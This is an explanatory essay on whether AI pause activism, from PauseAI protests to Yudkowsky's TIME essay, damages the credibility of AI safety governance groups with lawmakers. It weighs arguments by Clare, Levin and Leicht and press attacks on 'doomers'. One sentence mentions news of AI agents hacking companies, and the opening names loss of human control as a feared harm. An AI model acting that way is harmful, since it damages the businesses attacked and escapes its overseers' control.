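# Does AI pause activism damage the credibility of AI safety policy?

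## Pause activists, governance groups and what they disagree about

AI safety policy consists of the laws, standards and international agreements that people have proposed, and in a few places passed, to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. The harms range from AI help with weapons to a loss of human control over systems more capable than any person, and some prominent AI researchers think the worst outcome is human extinction. People who worry about these harms disagree about what to do. Pause activists campaign in public, including on the street, for a halt or moratorium on developing more powerful AI. Governance groups, which include think tanks, fellowships, advocates and funders, do research, draft bills and talk privately to officials to win more modest rules.

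Some people in the governance groups say that the activists' talk of extinction and demands for a halt have led lawmakers to see every safety proposal as the work of "doomers". This mostly hostile label refers to people who think AI catastrophe is likely, but opponents often apply it to anyone who favours safety rules. The groups fear losing credibility, meaning policymakers' willingness to meet them, believe their claims and act on their proposals. The activists answer that lawmakers won't act on even a good proposal until voters press them.

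### Three documents from the spring of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. Dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, it called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. Much of the rest is an ordinary governance programme: a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

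Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the Future of Life Institute's open letter on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by 5 May there were 27,565. Some worked in policy, including the heads of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and of The Future Society, a think tank. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff said they did not want to ban AI research in general or products already for sale. They also conceded that some signatories did not fully agree with them and that someone had added false names to the list.

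Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought six months was far too short. His TIME essay that month, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down large clusters of AI chips, track every AI chip sold, and cap computing power, lowering the cap over time. His enforcement proposals drew the most argument. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

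People began arguing about credibility as soon as the essay appeared. Many of the early reactions came on a forum for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and whose donors have funded much AI safety work. One commenter there predicted that the essay would fail and that "we lose credibility" with people who had been sympathetic. Another had sent it to four friends outside the field. One friend thought it sensible to slow AI development drastically, while another wanted safeguards but found the essay overwrought. Someone else doubted that the harm could spread far, because so many well-known people were now voicing worry about AI that nobody could treat them as a single camp. Four friends are too few to show how the public reacted, but people still hold roughly the same positions as those in the thread.

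The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement on 30 May. The center, a San Francisco research and advocacy nonprofit, had written that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was the plainest extinction claim of that spring. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies went on training larger models. The signatories did not ask for a pause, a law or a treaty. According to the preamble to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the aim was to make such worries easier to voice and to show how many experts held them.

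### PauseAI and its neighbours

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023 with a server on the chat service Discord. The group now has national groups in more than fifteen countries and, by its own account, has spent less than $600,000 in total. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which is a separate organisation.

The group's central demand is a treaty signed by all UN member states (PauseAI, 2024). It would create an agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve large training runs and the release of new models. Nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it had over 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training took over 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if its developers expected it to outperform GPT-4. Narrow systems,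 such as those that look for cancer in medical images, would not be restricted. Some details are rough, such as the possible threshold of a billion parameters for requiring the agency's approval, which is a thousand times lower than the 10^12 figure and would cover models that a hobbyist can train. In the long term, the proposal would also limit the publication of training algorithms and progress in computer hardware.

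PauseAI (2025) took GPT-4 out of the headline and asked for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". The treaty stayed. Elmore, in *Pause World*, puts the American group's demand in the same terms, and PauseAI's *Theory of Change* gives the reason: stopping alone is so costly that the group expects no single company or country to do it. (Both versions of the proposal nonetheless urge individual countries, above all the United States, to pause right now.)

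Pause protests drew small crowds for years. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. A London protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that the march of February 2026 reached about 300 people at its peak. PauseAI held that march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI. In September 2026, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, Foot reports, after news of AI agents hacking companies and a public warning from the researcher Jacob Coxon that AI might kill everyone. But signing up takes little effort, and the group's march through London that autumn drew hundreds, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

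PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Stop AI, a separate group in San Francisco, does not, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest for it. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down those offices over an alleged threat from an activist with reported ties to Stop AI, and both groups issued statements condemning violence. Other activists use tactics that are legal but harder to ignore than a permitted march. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025 because, he told Transformer, a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company.

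Trazzi now leads Stop the AI Race, whose march past AI company offices in San Francisco in July 2026 drew more than 200 people. The group wants an international agreement to stop training larger models while existing ones stay in use, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices*. The demand has also spread well beyond people who worry mainly about extinction. On 20 October 2026, activists in 50 American cities and college campuses walked out for a freeze on AI development. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes placards outside OpenAI about unelected technology companies and the water that data centres use. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had founded the organiser, Irreplaceable, that August. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page lists National Nurses United and the Women's March among the partners. Few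 of these organisations have any history in AI safety, so lawmakers may now hear calls for a freeze from groups outside the field, such as a nurses' union.

### The governance groups

Governance groups are less visible than pause activists because much of their work happens in offices. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford University, publishes research on how states could regulate advanced AI and trains people to work on the problem. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for fellows with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on safety duties for the largest models. All three organisations have received money from Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder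 Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it has long been the largest philanthropic funder in the field.

Transformer calls this approach the "inside game" and credits it with the transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the British government's AI Security Institute, and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. But Donald Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act.

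Both camps can read that record as support. Activists can see it as evidence that rules without organised voters behind them do not survive a change of government. Governance groups can see it as evidence that the political opening is narrow and that the field has little room for allies who, in the words of the policy writer Anton Leicht, look like "perceived crackpot protesters". The two camps mostly agree that the danger is serious, but they disagree about what to ask for now, whom to ask, and whether one group's public requests affect how another's are received.

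Some organisations fall between the pause activists and the governance groups. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* introduces a draft agreement under which states would pause AI only once government safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. Researchers at MIRI favour a more radical policy, a full halt, but advocate it quietly. They have worked on the text of a treaty, which Scher (2025) presented at a seminar in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

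### Rhetoric, protest and demands

Complaints about "the doomers" tend to conflate extinction rhetoric, protest and maximal demands, though each can occur without the others. Extinction rhetoric is any public statement that AI could kill everyone, whatever policy the speaker favours. Protest is a tactic that people can use for modest or extreme aims. A maximal demand, such as a global halt, goes far beyond what legislators are currently considering.

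| Who | Extinction rhetoric | Street protest | Maximal demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, statement of May 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter | Milder: "loss of control of our civilization" | No | Arguable: six months, largest models only |
| Yudkowsky in TIME | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scher and MIRI colleagues, draft treaty | Yes | No | Yes |
| PauseAI | Yes | Yes, lawful only | Yes |
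| Irreplaceable, walkout | Alongside other complaints | Yes | Yes |

The remedy depends on what puts lawmakers off. If it is the word "extinction", Hinton and the heads of the labs share the blame, and the governance groups would have to change their own vocabulary before criticizing protesters' signs. If it is protest, a draft treaty promoted without protests should do no harm. If it is the size of the demand, making the same demand in a policy briefing instead of at a protest would make little difference.

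The audience needs to be specified just as carefully. Credibility, as defined above, means credibility with lawmakers and their staff. Reporters usually want conflict or novelty, and a hunger strike supplies both. The public mostly encounters AI policy through the news, if at all. The same protest could embarrass a committee aide, earn a friendly article and leave voters unmoved. A poll in which most Americans favour a pause is no evidence that the aide will return a think tank's call, and a scornful column may reflect only the columnist's view. The audiences do affect one another, since aides read the papers and politicians read polls, but that influence needs to be shown in each case.

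Suppose an aide dismisses a modest reporting bill as "doomer stuff." She clearly has a low opinion of AI safety, but her remark doesn't show where it came from. To blame activists, we would need to know what she would have thought if nobody had marched or called for a halt, and we can't observe that. Without the activists, the heads of the leading labs would still have signed a warning of extinction. Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, would still have had every reason to make safety rules look hysterical. Timing is a poor guide too, because activism and political opinion can shift together without either causing the other. People rushed to join PauseAI UK in September 2026 because of alarming news about AI, and politicians saw the same news. It also isn't obvious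 that the aide would have thought better of the bill if there had been no activists, since she might never have heard of AI safety.

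## The argument that radical demands discredit moderate policy

Three writers have done the most to explain why radical demands might discredit moderate AI policy: Stephen Clare in October 2023, Trevor Levin in 2024, and Anton Leicht in two essays of September 2025 and March 2026. None of them ran a study. They reason from how officials, opponents and movements usually behave, so their arguments are predictions that evidence could support or contradict. Their objections differ. Clare thinks it is hard to win support for a pause. Levin worries about proposals far outside what Washington will consider. Leicht first opposed building a popular movement at all, and later opposed the pause itself.

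### Clare and the housing campaigners

Stephen Clare published *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* on 23 October 2023. He had been a research fellow at the Forethought Foundation, and by May 2024 he was working on international AI institutions at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. He later joined the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where he oversees research programmes.

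Clare's model was the opponents of new housing, whom critics call NIMBYs, for "not in my back yard". They rarely say they are against houses, but they say houses should be affordable, suit the neighbours and not destroy habitat. If builders can't meet all those conditions, nothing gets built. His main example is the Campaign to Protect Rural England, which he considers the most effective anti-housebuilding organisation in Britain. Its campaigns in the 1940s helped shape a planning system that still grants permission sparingly.

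Clare argued that AI campaigners could copy this. Governments would make companies prove that a new model was safe before releasing it, and would add independent audits, ethics reviews, public risk reports and compensation for people who lose work to automation. Companies might find these conditions hard to meet, which he thought fair given the danger. He expected such a programme to win more support than a halt, and thought it closer to what people in the field want, since most of them hope for safe AI rather than an end to AI.

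Clare's essay argues that a pause is hard to win support for. It doesn't claim that demanding one hurts people who campaign for other policies, though people now cite its title as if it settled the question of credibility. A demand can have no chance of success without harming other campaigns. One early reader wanted the campaigns for a pause and for strict regulation to run at the same time, so that PauseAI's more extreme demand would make strict regulation look moderate.

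Other readers doubted the comparison with housing. Campaigners opposed genetically modified crops, nuclear power and solar geoengineering by name, and some of them won. Building firms are also much weaker than AI companies, and housing matters less to relations between great powers. The most awkward objection was that the programme itself would be a pause if nobody yet knows how to prove an advanced model safe, since the law would require that proof. Campaigners would then have to decide whether to admit this.

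Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, then colleagues at the AI company Conjecture, responded to that argument in a post from the same autumn. They described meeting many people in AI safety who privately thought that progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly backed something milder because a blunt demand would reduce their influence. They called this lying, even when every sentence was true, because it predictably left listeners with a false belief.

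Leahy and Alfour add a strategic charge to the moral one, that every insider who stays quiet makes it harder for the next person to speak. They said that people had often told them they were a minority voice even within AI safety. They were especially angry about responsible scaling policies, which are company pledges to tighten safeguards as models become more capable. On their account, moderates discredit radicals, as when Anthropic's Dario Amodei used these pledges to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

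One commenter on the post pointed out that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone, as long as they don't deny preferring $20. Another asked whether most staff at Open Philanthropy or the AI labs really believed that all progress should stop. If they didn't, the rule would cause people to suspect them of dishonesty when they simply disagreed.

Those replies seem right about anyone who states their real preference when asked. They are less convincing for a campaign modelled on Clare's housing opponents, if its members privately hope that no company can meet the conditions. Such a campaign would also risk its own credibility, because a lawmaker who sponsored a safety test and later found that the campaign had designed it as a ban would have good reason not to listen to the campaign again.

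### Levin on windows, wells and ratchets

Levin joined Open Philanthropy in June 2023. The Org, a directory of company staff, lists him as a program associate for AI governance and policy. He helped decide where Open Philanthropy's AI governance money went, but he posts on forums as tlevin in a personal capacity.

Part of Levin's complaint in 2024 was that AI safety people relied too much on the metaphor of the Overton window, the range of policies that mainstream politicians can discuss without looking extreme. Activists often defend a radical demand by saying that it will widen the window. The concept also allows for a demand that backfires and narrows the range, but the metaphor makes that outcome easy to forget because, as Levin joked, people don't accidentally close real windows while trying to open them.

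Levin wanted more attention to two other models of advocacy. In the first, poisoning the well, a radical proposal makes its proponents, their allies and their other ideas look unreasonable. In the second, the ratchet, advocates win small changes that are hard to reverse and that make the next step smaller. His impression was that effective people in Washington mostly use the ratchet. He cited the agriculture lobby, which makes friends in every office and collects subsidies worth tens of billions of dollars a year without making one enormous request.

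His favourite example from AI was the reporting rule in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models. This modest rule gave an office the job of collecting the information and gave officials practice in using it. A later Congress could then expand an existing system, which is easier than creating one. But the argument assumes that such steps are hard to reverse, and Trump rescinded the order when he took office. Officials may keep what they learned, but the companies no longer had to report under the order.

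A reader with long experience in Washington objected to the ratchet on other grounds. Congress passes few bills now, and those it does pass tend to be enormous, such as a health-care overhaul, a tax cut, a semiconductor package, or a must-pass bill that includes many small proposals. On this view, the system rewards big requests. But must-pass bills could just as easily support Levin's argument, because legislators can add a small reporting clause to one but not a global moratorium.

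Levin objected to proposals that particular governments or companies take particular radical actions, and singled out Yudkowsky's essay in TIME. He didn't object to all frank talk about extinction, and he praised the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, Hinton's departure from Google and Bengio's writing on loss of control. He said he was unsure whether the Future of Life Institute's pause letter had helped or hurt. Because his criticism concerns maximal demands, it would apply to a polite policy paper that called for airstrikes on data centres, but not to a Nobel laureate who warned of human extinction on television.

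Another critic replied that radical beliefs don't discredit moderate proposals, and that officials object to visitors who are ignorant, rude or vague about what they want. Levin agreed that being radical and being uninformed are different faults, but thought they were connected. An unfamiliar demand needs a better explanation than a familiar one, and is usually more complicated to carry out. Amending the Export Control Reform Act, which governs what American companies may sell abroad, is a small and well-understood job. An agency that licenses training runs would be a new institution with new powers, so its advocates have many more chances to make a mistake in front of an aide.

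Levin also said that he knew of little systematic evidence for either side, and he asked for studies. A year later, in *Skepticism towards claims about the views of powerful institutions* (2025), he advised caution about claims of what powerful institutions think, because bias and incentives can distort them, especially when the reported view matches the speaker's own. That advice applies to his own impression of Washington and to his critics' impressions.

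### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht went further in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, an essay he published in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, in September 2025. He had studied the democratic governance of AI as a doctoral student at Bayreuth University. By spring 2026 he was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and had previously worked in parliament, government and public affairs in Germany and the EU.

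He was worried about the plan, then gaining money and followers, to build a popular constituency for AI safety and use it to pressure lawmakers. Part of his case does not concern credibility. He argued that useful policy requests keep changing as the technology changes, while a mass movement needs a fixed and simple demand. A movement founded on a pause at GPT-4's level, or on a threshold of 10^25 operations, would by 2025 have been stuck with a demand that was no longer workable. It would also attract people who cared more about jobs, the environment or big technology companies, and they might take it over.

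PauseAI's record gives this prediction mixed support. The group dropped GPT-4 from its headline demand in 2025, a kind of change that movements should find very hard under Leicht's theory. But the walkout of October 2026, with its placards about water use and unelected executives, closely resembles the broad anti-AI coalition that he expected to crowd out the safety message.

The rest of his case is about reputation. That part, Levin's argument, and the essay Leicht wrote six months later together describe four ways activism could make governance groups lose credibility. It is useful to separate them because each would leave different evidence.

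### Guilt by association

Officials deal with far more subjects than they can study. In Levin's account, they therefore judge an unfamiliar proposal by quick signs, such as who supports it, whether experts agree, and whether the people behind it seem sensible. An aide who knows about AI safety only from a hunger strike may judge the next person who comes to discuss it by that.

Leicht adds a reason to expect this in AI in particular. Few people outside a small expert audience know the arguments or the organisations, so most have no existing impression to weigh against a visible protest. His precedent is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist donor whose exchange collapsed in 2022 and whom a jury later convicted of fraud. Leicht says the affair hurt AI safety badly, even though he thinks it drew little press compared with what visible protests tend to get.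 Shared funding strengthens the association, because officials can easily treat protesters and policy researchers as one group when the same donors pay for both.

If this is how the harm happens, it should be worst when officials know little about AI and when an organisation has visible links to activists. It should grow after a widely reported protest. It should be slight for a think tank whose staff have advised the same committee for years, because the committee already has better evidence about them.

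For the same reason, Leicht recommends narrow organisations that speak for one constituency on one issue. His model is Encode, a youth-led group that has worked on legislation against AI-generated sexual images of children and would be hard to mistake for a doomsday movement. The Bankman-Fried case is weaker evidence for his mechanism than he suggests, because it shows that a scandal about stolen money can discredit a donor's other causes. A lawful march for an unpopular policy is much less serious and may do less damage to the reputation of related causes.

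### Ammunition for opponents

On this account, opponents damage the field's credibility by repeating what activists say. Leicht expects AI safety's rich opponents to attach every excess of a movement to the whole field. Movements almost inevitably produce such excesses, because they need allies whom a think tank would avoid and some of their members will overstate things in public. The obvious example is the line about airstrikes in Yudkowsky's essay. Levin reported that "bombing datacenters" still came up in conversation as an example of what doomers want.

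If this argument is right, opponents should quote real activists when they attack moderate bills, and those attacks should persuade lawmakers more than general complaints about red tape would. Such quotations are easy to find, but it is much harder to establish whether they change votes.

The standard reply is that opponents of regulation have a strong incentive to call any rule extreme, however mild. They will also tell moderates that radicals are hurting the cause, hoping the moderates will settle for even weaker rules. If so, governance groups that denounce activists are helping the opponents of regulation.

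Levin answered that this objection could be used to dismiss any criticism, because people who oppose a policy always have a motive to play down the reasons for it. He added that radicals have incentives too. Their organisations raise money by promising that a bold strategy will work, and on some forums radicals gain standing by treating concern about practical obstacles as cowardice.

Levin's answer is sufficient against an accusation of bad faith, since a claim about Washington can be true even if lobbyists enjoy repeating it. But it doesn't address another version of the objection, which is that opponents would have called a transparency bill extreme anyway. If so, activists are to blame only for the extra harm an attack does when it includes a real quotation. There may well be some extra harm, since a real sentence about airstrikes is more useful to opponents than an invented one, but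 it is smaller than the harm done by the whole "doomer" image.

### Real support that looks bought

Astroturfing means presenting a funded and organised campaign as spontaneous public support. Leicht fears that a deliberately built movement would make real public concern look like astroturfing, and that lawmakers would then discount all of that concern.

Leicht draws this lesson from the summer of 2025, when 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a federal bill. He says the opposition that mattered came through populist right figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. Senators believed it was authentic, and the ban's supporters had no good reply. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year organising conservative voters, he argues, the supporters could have traced the voters' phone calls back to that funding. Leicht says in a footnote that the ban's supporters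 couldn't make this argument only because PauseAI's part in the fight was so small compared with Bannon's. He reports that senior administration officials were already watching which safety funders paid for which advocates, and readily dismissed input they could link to those funders.

Advocates of movement-building answer that votes count no matter who prompted them. Leicht thinks this misreads how politicians use protest, because a senator cares mainly about whether 5,000 anti-AI voters reflect a mood shared by millions. If she learns that an organiser recruited them one by one, they become much weaker evidence of that mood.

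One would then expect officials to ask who funds a campaign before they react to it, and to discount letters and calls once they know. They would probably also discount people who have no connection with the organisers, such as a worried parent who rings her senator the same week.

This is perhaps the most original part of Leicht's case, but it would count against nearly all organised politics. Trade unions and churches recruit members, pay staff and tell people when to call their representatives, and lawmakers don't usually dismiss them for it. Leicht told one critic that he had no objection to ordinary people joining the debate, only to the strategic incubation of a movement, but the difference between incubating a movement and organising one is not obvious. A group that names its donors and has actual members isn't astroturfing under the usual definition. The danger he describes is greatest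 when a large amount of money comes from one source and stays hidden until an opponent finds it.

### Moderates who condemn the pause

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. Days later Leicht predicted in *Press Play To Continue* that many of their colleagues would denounce the moratorium to show that they take AI's risks seriously without seeming hostile to growth or technology. Leicht considered this a very easy way to do so, because it pleases donors, loses no support among moderate voters and makes the lawmaker's own position look balanced.

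The prediction is easy to check against speeches and press releases. If it is right, lawmakers will begin to introduce their AI proposals by saying that they oppose a pause, and those who had never considered one will come out firmly against it. Leicht adds that the bill's origins make matters worse, because ideas that unite the populist left and the populist right, such as a cap on credit card interest, have a poor record in Congress, and moderates take the alliance itself as a sign that nobody has thought the policy through.

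But it isn't clear that governance groups would lose from this. A senator might say, "I oppose Sanders's moratorium, and that's why I'm proposing safety audits." That hurts the pause but may help the audits, which look restrained next to a moratorium. Leicht remarks that pause advocates can't have wanted to provide such a foil, but governance groups might be quite happy with it. The senator's condemnation hurts them only if she opposes the moratorium without proposing audits, or if she rejects the worry about AI along with the remedy.

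### The missing moderate wing

That example shows a positive radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical wing raises support for its moderate wing. Leicht accepts that such effects exist. In 2025 he wrote that much research finds benefits for moderates as long as the public sees them as clearly distinct from the radicals. He doubted that AI safety groups could keep that distance, given their shared donors and history.

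A contributor to the discussion of Levin's argument had made a similar point by comparing AI policy with American abortion politics. Anti-abortion protesters could be loud and uncompromising while Senator Mitch McConnell patiently worked on judicial appointments, and the contributor said nobody confused the two. But people who want to slow AI down often come from the same educated circles as the people drafting bills, so an outsider who hears an extreme demand from someone who looks like a policy expert may conclude that policy experts hold extreme views.

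By 2026 Leicht had a different objection. He argued that a radical flank can only help if a friendly moderate wing shares its broad goals and proposes gentler means, which then look reasonable by comparison. He saw no such wing in Congress. Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman responded to the moratorium within hours by attacking its whole premise, with phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First", instead of offering a softer version. A recent AI proposal from Senator Elissa Slotkin seemed to him to concern an entirely different set of issues.

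He also thinks the usual compromise works badly in this field. A climate activist gains from almost any law that cuts emissions, even a weak one passed for the wrong reasons. But a moderate who borrows from the anti-AI coalition will probably adopt its popular concerns about jobs and drop those about catastrophe.

Leicht looked for the moderate wing among senators, but the idea of a radical flank usually concerns organisations within a movement. AI safety plainly has moderate organisations, and they share the activists' main worry. Leicht himself ends the essay with a gentler programme. It starts with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, then adds a supervised market for independent audits, and leaves room for targeted rules where the audits find gaps. That is close to what a friendly moderate wing would propose. It is also hard to reconcile with his earlier essay,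 in which he argued that the moderates stood too close to the radicals for anyone to tell them apart.

Politicians' reactions in the first hours after a bill's introduction show how they handle a surprise, but are weak evidence of what they will accept a year later. Any widening of the Overton window would have to show up over that longer period.

Leicht assumes that arguing for an international pause builds support for diluted versions of a pause. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that it also makes people aware of the danger, and so builds support for whatever would reduce it. The reply suggests that if people worried about extinction have any influence, the second-best result might be controls built into AI chips, which would let governments see or limit how companies use the chips. It also objects that Leicht assumes a stable political climate while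 public attention to AI is rising fast. Events since then have counted against that assumption. ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a later interview with Leicht, opens with the remark that the issue's prominence felt very different only six months before.

### A pause that might actually pass

Leicht also argues that safety advocates would not get the pause they want even if one became law. A pause could pass only with the support of a coalition of people worried about jobs, wealth, the environment and technology companies, who have bigger lobbies than people worried about extinction. In Leicht's view, when drafting the law gets difficult, safety advocates will lose the details that matter to them, above all the international treaty. Politicians facing an election will pass the domestic part, claim victory and leave the treaty for later.

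A pause in the United States alone would send chips, money and researchers elsewhere, quite possibly to countries that aren't democracies. A treaty could fail in the same way if even one country refused to join, because the industry would tend to move there. Leicht therefore thinks a pause that doesn't cover every country would be worse than no pause.

According to the LessWrong reply, the American national security establishment would resist a unilateral pause, and the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht answered that this would require a remarkable balance of forces. The movement would have to be strong enough to get the law through Congress, and the security agencies strong enough to delay it for months or years while diplomats negotiated, but not to block it entirely. He also couldn't see how activists would win over 60 senators but not the president.

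Leicht's critic had likewise accused him of fine-tuning his scenario, since he seemed to imagine activists with exactly enough power to make a pause popular but not enough to shape it. Leicht replied that he feared safety advocates might fail to steer the anti-AI movement and still damage their own standing by joining it, which takes far less power than controlling the text of a law.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* and the exchange beneath it also make the point, which Leicht does not fully answer, that stopping is an obvious response to a frightening technology. If the slogan catches on in a movement where safety advocates have little influence, other people would probably have thought of it anyway. The activists would therefore deserve less blame for a bad moratorium, but also less credit for a good one.

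### When the damage would be worth it

Suppose that Levin and Leicht are right that activism lowers the chance of moderate policy. It could still be worthwhile if it raised the chance of something better. Activism does net harm when

On this argument, pause activism does more harm than good if the fall in the chance of moderate policy, multiplied by the value of that policy, is greater than the rise in the chance of a pause, multiplied by the value of a pause.

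The numbers in this example are illustrative, and no one has measured them. Suppose a well-designed international pause would reduce risk by 100 units, and activism raises the chance of the pause from 1% to 2% but lowers the chance of a moderate package of audits and reporting rules from 40% to 30%. The expected gain is 1% of 100, or 1 unit, and the expected loss is 10% of the moderate package's value.

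| Value of the moderate package | Expected loss | Expected gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 1 | Net harm of 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Break-even |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | Net benefit of 0.5 |

The facts about lawmakers are the same in every row. Someone who thinks audits and reporting rules would achieve nearly a third as much as a pause should want the activists to stop, while someone who puts the figure at a twentieth should want them to continue, even if they agree that the activists have made the think tanks' work harder. Much of the dispute over credibility is really a disagreement about how much moderate policy would achieve. The LessWrong reply calls Leicht's programme clearly inadequate and asks what its supporters would do if an audit found a system too dangerous to build. For someone who expects so little from moderate policy, a large loss of goodwill in Washington would hardly matter.

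Levin's ratchet changes this calculation, because a small law may be worth more than its direct effects. If the pessimist who values the package at 5 units also believes that passing it would raise the chance of a later pause by ten percentage points, its value to her rises by 10 units to 15. The expected loss from activism then rises to 1.5 units, so activism does net harm even on the assumptions of someone who thinks only a pause would be enough. Levin conceded that the ratchet needs time. He accepted that if dangerous systems are about three years away, one might as well take a 2% chance on the policy that would work, but he thought small steps were still better with five years.

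The calculation should also include Leicht's second-best pause, a badly designed American moratorium. If activism raises the chance of such a law by two percentage points, and the law would do 40 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.8 units. This reduces the gain from activism from 1 unit to 0.2, so activism does net harm if the moderate package is worth more than 2 units. But according to the LessWrong reply, some safety advocates would welcome the delay from a data-centre moratorium even without the other parts. If they valued it at plus 20 units, the gain would rise to 1.4, and activism would do net harm only if the package were worth more than 14.

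Research on lawmakers can provide some evidence about the fall from 40% to 30%, though it can't settle how much an audit or a treaty would reduce the risk. The claim that activism damages credibility depends on that fall, and Clare, Levin and Leicht don't estimate its size. If a radical flank makes audits look moderate, the figure might instead rise above 40%, and governance groups would then benefit from the activists whether or not a pause happened.

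## Press reports and opponents' writings: who was called a doomer, and why

Leicht expects opponents of AI safety to use radicals' words against the whole field. Newspaper investigations and hostile essays are convenient for checking this because they are public and can be compared on whom the writer names, what the writer complains about, and whether the writer blames a protest, a demand for a pause or talk of extinction. They show whom critics chose to name, but not what readers such as Senate aides believed afterward, which few of the writers tried to find out.

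The attacks on "doomers" began before the investigations. *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) reports that Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, attacked them in a 7,000-word manifesto in early June 2023. He later said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). By the time the manifesto came out, the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay were more than two months old, and the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement had been public for about a week. PauseAI UK's first protest that year drew two people. Andreessen therefore had plenty of extinction rhetoric to react to, but almost no protest. He also invests in technology companies, so he would have had reason to object to any rules that looked likely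 to pass. He wrote because he thought the alarm was working, which is consistent with either explanation.

### Rishi Sunak's advisers

Politico's European edition published Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* on 14 September 2023. Most of the people she named worked in or near the British government. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired its AI taskforce, and Matt Clifford was helping to prepare its AI safety summit. Clarke linked them to research institutes with roots in Oxford and Cambridge, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, and to the EA donors who supported those institutes. Three of the taskforce's four new partner organisations had received money from EA donors.

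Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Clarke that the focus on future catastrophe was a dangerous distraction from the harms of existing AI. Other critics worried that institutes with close ties to AI companies were advising the state on how to regulate those companies.

According to Clarke, the pause letter and the extinction statement contributed to the press coverage that led Sunak to say he was looking carefully at such risks. Aitken said that extinction arguments had been "on the fringes of credible discussion" and that this had changed dramatically in six months. She was complaining that the idea had gained credibility.

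Some of Clarke's critics wanted stricter rules. Andrea Miotti, a colleague of Leahy and Alfour at Conjecture, complained that people in this branch of EA had become "very subservient to the AI companies". Readers who came away suspicious of EA might have been influenced by the radical side of the argument.

In response, a government spokesperson disputed that EA had shaped policy, and another said Clifford was not part of the core movement. Michael Levine of Open Philanthropy said that people inspired by EA had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many of its grantees backed strong regulation over the industry's objections. Haydn Belfield, an EA at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said that groups like his had lobbied the government for years. He wasn't sure they had become any better at it and just thought "the world's gotten worse."

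Clifford's own advice comes closest to the charge against activists. At an EA conference that June, he urged the audience to join the government but warned that hyping apocalyptic risks rarely works with policymakers. He was advising people who hoped to become officials on how to talk about extinction risk.

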